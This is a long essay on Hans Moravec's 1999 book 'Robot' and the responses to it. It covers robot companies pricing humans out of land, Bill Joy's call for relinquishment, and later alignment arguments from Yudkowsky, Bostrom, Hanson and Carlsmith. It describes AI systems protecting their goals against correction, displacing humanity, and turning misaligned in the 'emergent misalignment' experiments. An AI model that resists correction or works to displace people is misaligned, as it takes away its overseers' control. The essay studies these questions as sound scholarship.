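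In 1993, Moravec had worried instead that people without wages would leave robot companies with warehouses full of unsold goods, which would give the companies a reason to want humans to have money. In the new argument, the companies sell to one another, so they can prosper without human customers, and they compete with people for land and energy.

People could be priced out of food even if robots made other goods cheap. Robots might make a shirt for almost nothing, because most of its cost is labor, but they cannot make more sunlight fall on a field. Suppose a farmer can pay $500 a year for a hectare, while a computing company can pay $5,000 to use it for solar panels. The owner will rent it to the computing company, and if this happens everywhere, bread will become expensive however little it costs to bake.

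A sum with invented numbers shows how little time a fixed income buys. Suppose that rent takes 1% of a person's income, that the income never changes, and that the rent doubles every year. After *t* years the rent takes this share of the income:

$$0.01 \times 2^{t}$$

The share reaches 100% when *t* is about 6.6, so the rent exceeds the whole income in the seventh year. If robot output also doubles every year, a pension that starts at the same amount but is a fixed share of that output doubles every year too.

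| Years from the start | Rent as share of a fixed income | Rent as share of a pension tied to robot output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 16% | 1% |
| 6 | 64% | 1% |
| 7 | 128% | 1% |

Being rich helps little if income is fixed. A person with ten times the income starts with rent at 0.1% of income and can afford it for only about 3.3 years longer.

The pension works under more general conditions too. Let *h* be the fraction of all matter, energy and space that humans use, let ρ be the yearly price of all of it as a share of robot output, and let *s* be the share of output that goes into the pension. Output appears on both sides and cancels, so people can pay their way as long as

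$$s \ge h\rho$$

If humans use 1% of the resources, and all the resources cost half of everything the robots produce, a tax of 0.5% is enough. This assumes the resources humans use are of average value, and good land on Earth might well cost more. Even so, the tax could be tiny, and it could fall further as machines spread into space and the human share of resources shrank.

An economist might object that people could still earn something, since a stronger party with limited time gains by leaving some jobs to a weaker one, even if it is better at all of them. This is a good argument when superior workers are scarce, but a company that can copy robots cheaply is limited only by the materials to build them and the power to run them. Gains from trade also don't guarantee that people's wages will buy enough food. Case sided with Moravec and expected most labourers to become unemployable at any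 wage. Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, was willing to imagine a future in which the marginal value of human labour falls to zero, but he had "the gravest doubts" about the robot forecasts behind it.

People who own land or shares would be better placed than people who live on wages, as Hanson had pointed out in 1993. A woman who owned the hectare would benefit from the bidding for it. But her ownership would depend on the law protecting it, and the machines would be far better than she is at managing her property. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a magazine account of the book, Moravec's automated corporations would have human owners only in name.

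Moravec answers his own argument by noting that nobody lives in a completely free marketplace. Governments force people and companies to do things that the market would not, above all by collecting taxes. He wrote that this power, used judiciously, could support humans "in high style on the fruits of robot labor, perhaps for a long while". In 1993 he had presented the human vote and the tax on robot companies mainly as protection against poverty and monopoly, but in *Robot* they protect humans from extinction.

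Something similar has happened among humans. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted their tenants because sheep farmers would pay more for the land. Most of the tenants had no vote. Parliament extended the vote to many of them in 1884, and two years later it gave small tenant farmers secure tenure and set up a commission to fix fair rents. The sheep farmers were as competitive as before, but the tenants they were outbidding could now vote to change the rules.

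The tax is less secure than its low rate suggests, because even half a per cent is a burden that an untaxed rival does not carry. It therefore has to fall on every company that competes for the same resources, but Moravec's wild machines pay nothing. Poor countries face a separate difficulty. Their one advantage is often cheap labour, which Case argued robots would make worthless, and he expected factories to move next to the markets they serve. In 1993 Moravec had hoped that low taxes would draw robot industry to such countries. If Case is right, some of them would have many voters but no robot industry to tax, and their people would be priced out first.

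### "To bow out when we can no longer contribute"

In his synopsis, Moravec says that each technical advance will bring profit, knowledge and comfort, but that machines that perform better than any human will also displace people from essential roles. "Rather quickly," he writes, "they could displace us from existence." He is "not as alarmed as many" by this, because he considers the machines "our progeny", mind children who are "ourselves in more potent form". Like earlier generations of children, he argues, they carry humanity's best hope for a long future, so people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

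Later writers quote these words, which are Moravec's own. Killheffer quotes the lines about displacement and alarm when discussing *Robot* in *Books*, a review column in the magazine *Fantasy & Science Fiction*. Moravec is describing a possibility, hence "could". His use of "behooves" matters more, because he is saying that people ought to make way, whereas much of what he had said earlier about the end of humanity was forecast, or reassurance that it would not be so bad.

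Moravec does not say whether bowing out means retiring or ceasing to exist, but the next paragraph of the synopsis suggests that he meant both, in that order. It says that people can probably arrange "a comfortable retirement before we fade away". Quoting only the earlier sentence makes him sound as if he wanted people to go at once, and mentioning only the retirement leaves out that they then fade away.

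Moravec's reason for humans to leave, that they no longer contribute, is odd in a family. Old people commonly stop contributing long before they die, and few of their children think they should therefore go. Moravec knew this, because he compares the tame machines to grown children who look after elderly parents. But he describes this care as if it were a contract with someone who might prefer to get out of it. He writes that "some" children "can be convinced" to look after their parents, that tame machines can be "induced" to support people "for a while", and that the relationship needs "advance planning and diligent maintenance".

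Moravec (1999) is warmer elsewhere in *Robot*, where he says that intelligent machines will grow from people, learn their skills and "share our goals and values", and can therefore be seen as "children of our minds". He mentions shared values in passing, as part of his reason for calling the machines children, and the claim fits poorly with the plan to induce and maintain those values. One way to reconcile the two is to suppose that machines start with human values and that some lose them once they are wild, a drift Moravec had described in 1993.

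Shared values would not stop robots from pricing humans out. The Highland landlords had human values, and they evicted people for a better rent. Suppose a thousand robot companies all feel as kindly toward people as the average human does. A company that lets people have land cheaply has less to spend on expansion, so the less generous companies gradually own more of the land. A law binding all the companies would solve this, as long as companies outside the law do not matter, and kind companies might even welcome one. Inherited values would make the tax easier to pass and keep, but they could not replace it.

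The Futurist printed the sentence about shared values in the same article as Moravec's remark that people may end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. These two statements are also consistent, because human values allow people to keep animals in zoos.

### The reviewers

Robert Killheffer had expected to enjoy the book. He had cheered for the chess computer Deep Blue and argued for years that machine minds were possible, and he agreed with much of Moravec's reasoning "in principle". But he could not accept a future in which no human goes to the stars. He reports that Moravec expected the machines to treat their human ancestors gently, on a peaceful and depopulated Earth, and to preserve people "in some form" if the machines' interests ever became incompatible with the planet's continued existence. This did not console Killheffer. He wondered whether his resistance was only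 nostalgia, but concluded, with some hesitation, that no species should accept extinction without a fight.

This argument is incomplete because only individuals can accept or refuse anything, and most of them want to go on living and to have descendants who do the same. That is enough to justify resistance if the machines would cut lives short. If people had fewer children over several centuries, it would be less clear who was being asked to resist, or what they would be resisting. Killheffer's other question, why anyone would choose such a future, is harder for Moravec to answer. People might decline to build these robots, or build them and keep them subordinate, and Killheffer suggested that Moravec's own book might create the mistrust that would lead them to do so.

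He also noticed that the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had expressed similar ideas before Moravec. In 1962 Clarke wrote that the machine was going to take over, and asked why anyone should expect the species to be immortal when no individual is. Ten years later he imagined humans living on in an Eden-like Earth while the machines went their own way. Clarke seems to have been undecided between these two futures, which Moravec tried to put one after the other.

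The philosopher Colin McGinn was more dismissive, though on a different point. In *Hello, HAL*, a review of three books about intelligent machines published in *The New York Times* on 3 January, McGinn (1999) thought the best was *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected humans to merge with their computers. According to Tech Monitor, he criticized all three for relying too heavily on the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation passes for human. He saw the test as an application of behaviourism, the doctrine that having a mind is just behaving in certain ways. Case, who liked *Robot* much better, also thought its argument depended heavily on the test.

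McGinn considered Searle's Chinese room a "devastating" objection to machine understanding, and he called the last chapter of *Robot* "bizarre and incomprehensible". Four days later Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, answered that computer scientists find the Chinese room absurd. A person following the rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce each second of intelligent conversation. He argued that the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols in those notes, even if the person understood nothing.

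Moravec's figure is low by his own standards. At 100 trillion instructions for a second of human thought, a clerk who carried out one instruction per second would need about three million years. Nobody can picture such a room, which helps explain why intuition fails here. But this does not refute Searle, who had replied to a similar point years earlier. If the man memorized all the rules and notes, Searle said, the whole system would be inside him, yet he still would not understand Chinese. Moravec could say that no human could memorize that much, and that a being who could might well have a second mind running inside the first. At that point the two sides have different intuitions about the same case.

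Moravec thought that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had a more interesting objection. Putnam argued that if a mind exists wherever somebody can interpret a pattern of activity as thinking, then rocks contain minds, given a sufficiently elaborate interpretation. Putnam took this as a reason to reject the theory, but Moravec accepted that rocks contain minds and explored the consequences in his last chapter.

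Jim Holt saw that this causes trouble for the rest of the book. If everything already has a mind, he asked, why should mind children labour to turn the universe into one? The same question applies to succession. Moravec asks people to give the machines every advantage because they carry humanity's hope for the future. But if any rock already holds every possible mind, including happy human ones, that hope does not depend on machines, and people have no reason to make way for them. Moravec would probably have replied that the minds in rocks are of no use to anybody who cannot talk to them. That is true, but it means that more matters than whether minds exist.

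Other critics doubted that companies would ever build such machines. The three books McGinn reviewed also prompted a symposium at Indiana University on 6 March 1999, "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", which drew more than 300 people. Gary Chapman, who directed a technology policy project at the University of Texas, described it in the Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species*. Rob Kling, who organized the symposium, said that industry wanted machines for narrow tasks and had little demand for general superintelligence. Holt similarly asked what profit there was in a robot that can do everything a human can, since unskilled labour already produces humans cheaply.

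This objection has held up poorly, because companies have since spent enormous sums on general-purpose AI. Moravec had the better argument even then. A machine that can do any job is worth developing if each partial version can do some job, and he planned his four generations of robots that way. Benjamin Kuipers, who headed computer science at the University of Texas, made a point that has held up better. He called AI one of the great scientific challenges, but added that knowing how to split atoms does not mean people should build an arsenal that could destroy life.

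### Bill Joy's reply

Joy took that thought much further. In the autumn of 1998, in a hotel bar at a technology conference, he heard Kurzweil and Searle arguing about whether robots could be conscious. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to read. The passage that troubled him most described two futures. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines make better ones, until switching them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else. Joy learned only when he turned the page that the passage's author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions were criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning.

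Joy came across *Robot* around the same time and found it "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". He quoted its passages on marsupials, bidding for matter and energy, and taxes, and called them "a textbook dystopia". He also quoted Moravec's view that the main job of the century would be "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries", and his warning about humans who turn themselves into unbounded superintelligent robots. In Joy's summary, Moravec believed that robots will eventually succeed people and that humans "clearly face extinction".

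This is a fair summary of the long run. Joy also printed the paragraph in which Moravec says that governments could keep people in comfort, so readers could see that the squeeze was conditional. The link with Kaczynski is looser than Joy implied. Kaczynski described machines gaining control because people depend on them, and an elite with power over the masses. The squeeze in *Robot* requires neither, since rising prices would push humans out even if they kept making every decision themselves. Moravec and Kaczynski roughly agreed about where technology was heading, but their politics were opposite, and Moravec welcomed that future.

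Joy had practical reasons for expecting worse than Moravec did. New work in molecular electronics had persuaded him that computing power could keep growing for another thirty years. He thought that by 2030 machines might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough for what Moravec and Kurzweil described. He saw "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to one that could make evolved copies of itself. Robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines worried him because they could all copy themselves, so one could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once.

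Joy had also spent his career trying to make software reliable, without much success by his own account. "We tend to overestimate our design abilities," he wrote. This criticism applies to the weakest part of Moravec's scheme, because the laws that are supposed to control the companies are very complicated software. When a fault crashes an ordinary program, somebody repairs it, but a fault in the scoring modules of a superintelligent company might show only as an unusual reading of the tax law. The company would be better at defending that reading than anyone in the finance ministry would be at challenging it.

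Joy also rejected the family comparison. He thought that a person who moved into a machine was unlikely to remain human in any sense that people understand, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He offered little argument for this beyond how different a robot's existence would be. Moravec could have answered that children are often very different from their parents, but this would not apply to uploaded people, who were supposed to be the parents themselves. Moravec had partly agreed with Joy about them, since he expected uploaded minds to merge and change until little of the original person remained.

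Joy could see no good defence against these technologies, because shields would themselves be dangerous. A microscopic immune system for the planet, for example, might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. Moving into space would leave most people behind. He concluded that the only remaining option was "relinquishment", which meant limiting both the development of technologies that are too dangerous and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

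Joy took the ban on biological weapons as his model. The United States gave them up unilaterally because it reasoned that they were hard to develop but easy for others to copy, and a treaty followed in 1972. For the new technologies he wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets so that companies could tolerate inspection, and an ethical code under which scientists would refuse dangerous work and report it. He admitted that this would be harder than for weapons, because commercial companies were doing the work. The treaty is also a weaker precedent than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years.

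### Moravec's answer

Moravec answered Joy in a panel discussion with Kurzweil, *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*. He thought that fear of change explained most of the alarm. On terrorism, he pointed to dynamite, which had presumably worried Alfred Nobel. The knowledge of how to make explosives has since spread everywhere, and some people do terrible things with it, but societies develop defences, much as living things evolved immune systems once other living things began to eat them. He said an engineered disease might do considerable damage if somebody released it, but a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had made it.

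Moravec put the chance of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero". In support, he cited Joy's own point that they need no rare materials or large facilities. He added that the incentive to continue was tremendous, because a company that makes one process slightly better grows at the expense of another company. He recalled that American manufacturers facing Japanese competition in the 1980s had a slogan, "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate".

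The immune system argument is a reasonable answer to the lone terrorist, because the defenders outnumber the attacker and science has made people safer from plague. It does not answer the passage Joy quoted from *Robot*, where the threat comes from the whole economy and machines come to outnumber and outthink the people who would have to mobilize. In that case, Moravec's argument from numbers counts against humans. He also suggested that robotics could let people escape engineered diseases altogether by becoming non-biological, but for anyone who wants to stay human, that is another way of giving up their place.

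His argument about competition is much better, but it is a problem for his own plan as well as Joy's. If competition stops firms from giving up a slight advantage, it will also make them try to escape a slight tax. A tax is still easier to enforce than a ban. One country can tax the companies on its territory whatever happens elsewhere, at least while they have some reason to stay, whereas one country that ignores a ban can undo it for everyone. But if governments could agree on the international rules that Moravec had told Blair the pension would need, they might also agree on limits to what companies build. His hope for those rules is hard to reconcile with his putting the chances of such limits at zero.

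John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who were calmer than either Joy or Moravec, replied to Joy by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists foresaw a nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who extrapolates a trend to its extreme, including Moravec. But while home power plants failed mainly because they were impractical, the apocalypse was avoided partly because governments worked hard to prevent it. Joy was asking for more of that work.

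Moravec did not change his view. On the same panel he quoted the space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who said that Earth is humanity's cradle but nobody can live in a cradle forever. He spent the rest of his talk on robots. He reviewed the earlier machines and why so few had sold, then described factory vehicles that ordinary workers could teach a new route and a vacuum cleaner that would need emptying about once a month. He still expected the four generations of universal robots to take thirty or forty years.

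## Would the machines keep human values? The objection and the replies since 2000

Moravec never gave more than a few sentences to the claim that machines would inherit human values, and other writers have since examined it much more closely. The claim combines three predictions, each of which could come true without the next: machines will inherit human knowledge, they will inherit human goals, and they will keep those goals while they redesign themselves.

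Someone can know what people want without wanting it for them. A swindler who preys on widows may understand their hopes better than their children do. Moravec's robot companies likewise have separate modules for planning and scoring. Living among people would give the planning module human knowledge, but somebody would still have to write the scoring module.

Machines could also acquire human goals and then lose them. People who enter politics to help the poor sometimes end up wanting mainly to stay in office, even though nobody argued them out of their original aims. A machine that redesigns itself is more vulnerable to this kind of change because it can rewrite the part of itself that determines its goals.

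### What the builders would have to pass on

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to judge and revise their morals.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not imagine, and that the future looks like this if things go right. His objection was therefore not a defence of human bodies or habits. Moravec hoped for something similar, but he expected the variety to come almost by itself as machines spread and specialised. Yudkowsky thought valuable things appear only when some mind values them and acts to create them.

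Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values but no wish to avoid repetition might find the one experience it rates highest and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discovery, could have that feeling forever without discovering anything. Another might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although he was unsure whether such a mind is possible.

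Yudkowsky argued that a mind can succeed without boredom if it explores efficiently. He was replying to the possible objection that every successful mind will need boredom, since a creature that never tries anything new misses opportunities. Suppose a gambler has ten slot machines and ten million pulls. The efficient method is to try each machine until it is fairly clear which pays best, and then to use that one for the remaining pulls. Almost any human would be sick of this within a day. The craving for novelty for its own sake seems to be a peculiarity of how humans evolved, so competition need not produce it in machines.

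This exposes a gap in Moravec's comparison of robots with children. Parents don't have to teach a child to be bored, feel pain or want company, because children are born with these tendencies, which their upbringing then shapes. Of Moravec's two kinds of heredity, genetic and cultural, he thought the cultural kind could do without the genetic, but much of what people value seems to come with the genes. A machine would have to get it from its design or its education.

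*Value is Fragile* is less convincing about how bad the result would be. Yudkowsky says that a full defence would draw on three quarters of his earlier blog posts, so the essay mostly states his conclusion. His examples also involve one mind that decides what happens everywhere. Moravec imagined countless Exes with different characters, and one that replayed its favourite moment forever would do little harm. The harm would be greater if most Exes descended from a few designs and lacked the same value.

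### What intelligence does not supply

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis challenges the hope that a clever enough machine would notice what its builders had left out and correct itself. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and by a final goal he means something an agent wants for its own sake. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating digits of pi forever.

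Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, because a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty grasps them. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Most people would call him irrational, but he could still plan very well, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

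Bostrom's thesis refutes the view that intelligence brings kindness with it, which Moravec did not hold, as his example of a rogue company shows. He relied on people to build good goals into robots and to bring the robots up well. Bostrom's claim is about which minds are possible, not which minds people will build, so it could be true even if every robot ever made were kind. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, which is even less informative about what is likely. Part of that version is the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

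Bostrom also lists ways to predict what a superintelligence will want, and two of them resemble Moravec's hopes. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If it is a copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though Bostrom warns that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Moravec's exile rule for uploaded people is consistent with that warning. Moravec's other hope, teaching, doesn't fit either description well, because a taught machine's goals don't come directly from a programmer or a brain.

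The thesis does weaken Moravec's case in two ways. It takes away the second chance, because greater intelligence would make a machine with the wrong goals better at pursuing them. It also undermines his description of the far future, in which machines turn raw matter into "purposeful thought". That description would also fit machines whose purpose was computing digits of pi, so it cannot show whether a successor is worthy.

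Machines that were indifferent to people would be dangerous too. Bostrom's paper argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as security and raw materials. He notes that humans might be a threat to such an agent, and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". *Robot* reaches a similar conclusion from an argument about rents and prices. In both accounts, people are safe only if the machines care about them or something forces the machines to act as if they did.

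Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one with humanlike values. The most capable machines of the 2020s, however, are language models, which companies train on a vast amount of human writing. These models discuss fairness, grief and boredom fluently. This is good evidence that machines can inherit human knowledge, including knowledge of human values, but it is harder to tell whether they also inherit the values.

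### The insecure code experiment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a little further training on a narrow task can undo some of the good behavior that developers have trained into a language model. They trained such models on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes, then asked them questions unrelated to programming. Some of the answers praised dictators or recommended crimes.

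The team called this "emergent misalignment" because narrow training had changed behaviour on subjects outside it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the work, notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model. Betley's team had another model score every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, roughly how well it agreed with good human values. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that incoherent answers would not be included. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% on a broader set of 48 preregistered questions.

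In the controls, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither, for the most part, did training on the same insecure code when the request presented it as material for a security course. So the faulty code alone cannot explain the result. The examples differed in what they implied about the person writing them. Quietly giving a customer dangerous code suggests bad character, but providing it to a class on request does not.

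One explanation is that training on bad code gives the model evidence about what kind of author it is imitating. The model has learned from human writing that people who betray a customer's trust tend to be unpleasant in other ways, so it shifts toward imitating an unpleasant author in general. The rival explanation is that training adjusts whatever internal settings help with the code, and some of those settings also affect unrelated behaviour.

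Nadaf tested these explanations on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same answers twice, once under an instruction that made the speaker dangerously reckless and once under one that made the speaker careful. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a pattern for "who is speaking", which was largely the same across four unrelated fields. After harmful training, 27.7% of a model's judged answers were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the pattern throughout that training, none were. Adding the pattern to a model without that training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This suggests that the bad character was available before the harmful training and that the training activated it.

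That preprint is by a single independent researcher, tested one model, and did not clearly reproduce Betley's main contrast. In 400 answers per version, the models trained on plain insecure code were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2% of the time. Those trained on the educational version, which should have been harmless, did slightly worse, at 4.5 to 8.0%. A more sensitive measure of the first training step favoured Betley's account, but the effect was small.

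Other work has confirmed the broad effect but cast doubt on the exact numbers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists reproductions with training data ranging from bad medical advice to reward hacks (ways of cheating on a task to get a good score). It also reports Minder and colleagues' objection that training on such narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate shifts substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that it is still unclear why a narrow lesson spreads so widely.

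The most important point for Moravec's claim is that human culture contains villains as well as saints, so a machine that learns from human writing learns how both behave. If the inference account is right, a model could connect faulty code with praise for dictators only because it had absorbed a detailed picture of human character. Human text seems to supply much of the detail in the "detailed reliable inheritance" that Yudkowsky asked for, but the reliability has to come from somewhere else. Nadaf's result does not settle whether text alone supplied the bad character, because developers had trained the model to be an assistant before the test.

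These findings also give Moravec some support. Most answers were still acceptable, and in Betley's study, changing the stated purpose of the training mostly prevented the damage. His hope that machines would be "shaped by our values" might come true if the people who train them are careful about which values the training implies.

### Keeping goals through redesign

In a 2012 paper, Bostrom gave a reason to expect that machines successfully taught human goals would keep them. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, whether by others or by itself. He calls this goal-content integrity.

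By the same argument, though, early mistakes would be harder to repair, because a machine would protect a slightly wrong goal just as firmly as a right one. The goals therefore have to be nearly right before the machine is strong enough to defend them, which leaves little time for the tuning that Moravec allowed.

Bostrom also names situations in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose. It might adopt honesty as a final goal, and let others inspect it, so that they will trade with it. It might have a goal about what sort of agent to become. Or it might drop part of its goals to save space, if storing or processing that part costs more than it is likely to be worth. In rough terms, an agent drops a clause when

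$$c > p\,L$$

where *c* is the cost of keeping the clause, *p* the chance that a situation will ever call for it, and *L* the loss if the clause is missing when it does.

A clause about human rights on a remote asteroid comes close to this case. Moravec expected the built-in laws to apply only rarely out there, so *p* is tiny. Storing the whole legal code would hardly matter to a superintelligence, but checking every plan against it might take more resources. A company that really cared about humans would still count *L* as enormous and keep the clause, whereas one that cared about humans only while they were customers would not.

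Accidental change is harder to rule out. If each redesign leaves the goals intact with probability *p*, and the redesigns are independent, the chance that the goals survive *n* redesigns is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 99.9%, that chance is about 37% after a thousand redesigns and less than 0.01% after ten thousand. A careful machine would do better by testing each new version before trusting it, as engineers do. But the test depends on the tester's goals, so an error that gets through once may also weaken the next test.

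Moravec's Exes would limit the risk by keeping their constitutions separate from the designs they often change. The insecure code experiment is a bad sign for this arrangement, because extra training on code also changed the model's character. If advanced machines resemble present ones, their designs and constitutions may not be separate enough to change one without changing the other. Nadaf kept the model's character steady during training, but this also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach.

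### What competition might remove

Even machines that copied their goals perfectly would compete with machines that had different goals. Bostrom examined this danger in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, arguing that evolution may continue to produce complex and intelligent things while gradually eliminating everything people care about. He presented two scenarios as possibilities worth preparing for, without claiming that either was likely.

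In one of them, uploaded or artificial minds hire outside modules to do some of their thinking. A mind might hand over its arithmetic, then its languages, then its planning, because specialized modules do each job better. These modules need not be conscious. Minds that hand over more get more done and multiply, until the economy consists of efficient modules trading with one another and nobody in it feels anything, even though each exchange along the way was sensible.

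In the other scenario, the survivors may be conscious but have no fun. Bostrom suggests that humour, music, art and play may have spread among humans partly because they show that someone would make a healthy, clever partner or ally. Minds that could inspect each other directly would not need such signals, and a mind that still spent a tenth of its time on them would lose ground to one that spent all its time working.

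Moravec had already described the first stages of this in 1992, when he expected uploaded people to discard their simulated bodies to save computing time. In Bostrom's scenarios, the trimming continues until it removes the things Moravec still valued. The scenarios also show what might happen to the Exes' constitutions. Moravec wrote that generosity, contentment, aggressiveness and wanderlust probably all have long-term consequences that simulations cannot fully reveal. He left it to Darwinian selection to determine which of these traits succeed, and selection seems unlikely to favor an Ex content with its one asteroid.

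Selection can work for a long time before anybody notices. Suppose that Exes holding 99% of all resources have a clause protecting humans, and that in each round of growth the clause leaves them with 1% less than they would otherwise have had. After *t* rounds, their share of the resources is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.99^{t}}{99 \times 0.99^{t} + 1}$$

| Rounds of growth | Share held by Exes with the clause |
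|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 200 | 93% |
| 400 | 64% |
| 600 | 19% |
| 800 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. For the first few hundred rounds the kind Exes look safe, and anyone who judged the system then would probably be reassured. The kind Exes grow more slowly in this example, but no Ex changes its mind.

Moravec could reply that selection would act less strongly on Exes than on animals, since he expected them to propagate "less by reproduction than reconstruction", with the same individuals living on and rebuilding themselves. It would still act, because an Ex that doubles in size or eats a neighbour comes to make up more of the population without having offspring. Moravec wrote that Darwinian selection would "remain the final arbiter".

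A better defence is that a kind Ex, if it understands the table, can grow as ruthlessly as its rivals, spend nothing on humans for now, and be generous once it is secure. Its kindness would then not slow its growth, so selection would not work against it. But humans would need its protection while it waited.

Moravec also had a possible answer about consciousness. He called a robot's ability to preview its own next moves "a kind of consciousness". If consciousness is something like that, competition should preserve it, because foresight helps robots compete. Readers who side with Searle will reply that a robot could have foresight without feeling anything. Either way, the argument gives no reason to expect jokes and music to survive.

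Bostrom thought that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be global coordination, with some authority that changes which minds succeed, for instance by taxing those that shed everything valuable. Moravec's plan for Earth includes controls of this kind, in its built-in laws and police clauses, but his plan for space does not. The selection objection therefore applies mainly to space, the part of his future that he called wild.

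### Hanson's reply about drift

Robin Hanson, who argued with Moravec on the Extropians' mailing list in 1993 and now defends machine successors, answers much of this by saying that human descendants' values will change too, perhaps beyond recognition. He therefore sees value drift as no special objection to machine heirs.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs will tend to inherit human values. He credits the phrase "mind children" to Moravec and Minsky. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. People want AIs to share their world, he argues, so they are giving AIs tendencies to value friendship, music, law and liberty. AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these on. This is close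 to Moravec's claim, but Hanson adds a commercial motive.

*Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases conversations in which Hanson developed the point about drift. Hanson told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that ancient people would dislike much about the present, because their descendants have abandoned their gods, neglected their family lines, talked back to their elders and put romance before duty. Hanson thinks people's values changed because their circumstances did, and that argument had little to do with it. If nobody thinks the ancients should have prevented us, he sees no good reason to prevent machines whose values will drift from ours in the same way.

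This is a strong reply to anyone who objects to machine heirs only because they will come to want different things, but it depends on the machines starting with values like ours. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs will have human values because companies will train them to fit into the human economy. An AI could fit in without sharing our values, just as a waiter can be charming without liking the customers. Carlsmith also doubts that the laws and social pressures that protect people now would still bind AIs that held most of the hard power.

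A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by observing that AIs need not form a united front, just as clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else but do not, because they do not think of themselves as one side. This counts against stories of a machine uprising, but it matters less for Moravec, since in *Robot* humans lose their livelihood to companies that compete with one another.

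In his more interesting answer, Carlsmith accepts Hanson's account of history. He argues that if human values would drift until our descendants made a world we would find worthless even after long reflection, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer human change more carefully. It would not be a reason to be relaxed about machines.

Hanson's appeal to the ancients does not help, because almost everybody is glad of the process that produced them. Carlsmith points out that beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad too. A more useful question is whether the ancients themselves, fully informed, would be glad that they did not hold us back. On a traditional view, Aristotle would be, since somebody could explain to him why slavery is wrong. But Hanson cannot give this answer, because he says that reason did little to change people's values.

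Carlsmith does not think this makes control attractive. If slight differences in values can ruin the future, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests, then other people's values are dangerous too, and the case for controlling machines starts to look like a case for controlling everyone. Carlsmith would leave room for changes that people would endorse on reflection, and he separates deciding which minds to create from tampering with minds that already exist. Creating a kinder being does not brainwash the crueller one who might have existed instead. The distinction is sound, but it places heavy demands on whoever decides which minds to create.

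Hanson's opponents also doubt that human values drift as widely as he says. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, because something about physical human beings has kept most past cultures tolerable to him. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, likewise suggested that biology limits what humans can come to value. Hanson answered that anthropology shows how malleable people are. It does, but only within one species whose members have much the same nervous system. If boredom, pain and the need for company are genetic, human values can drift only within limits that don't apply to machines.

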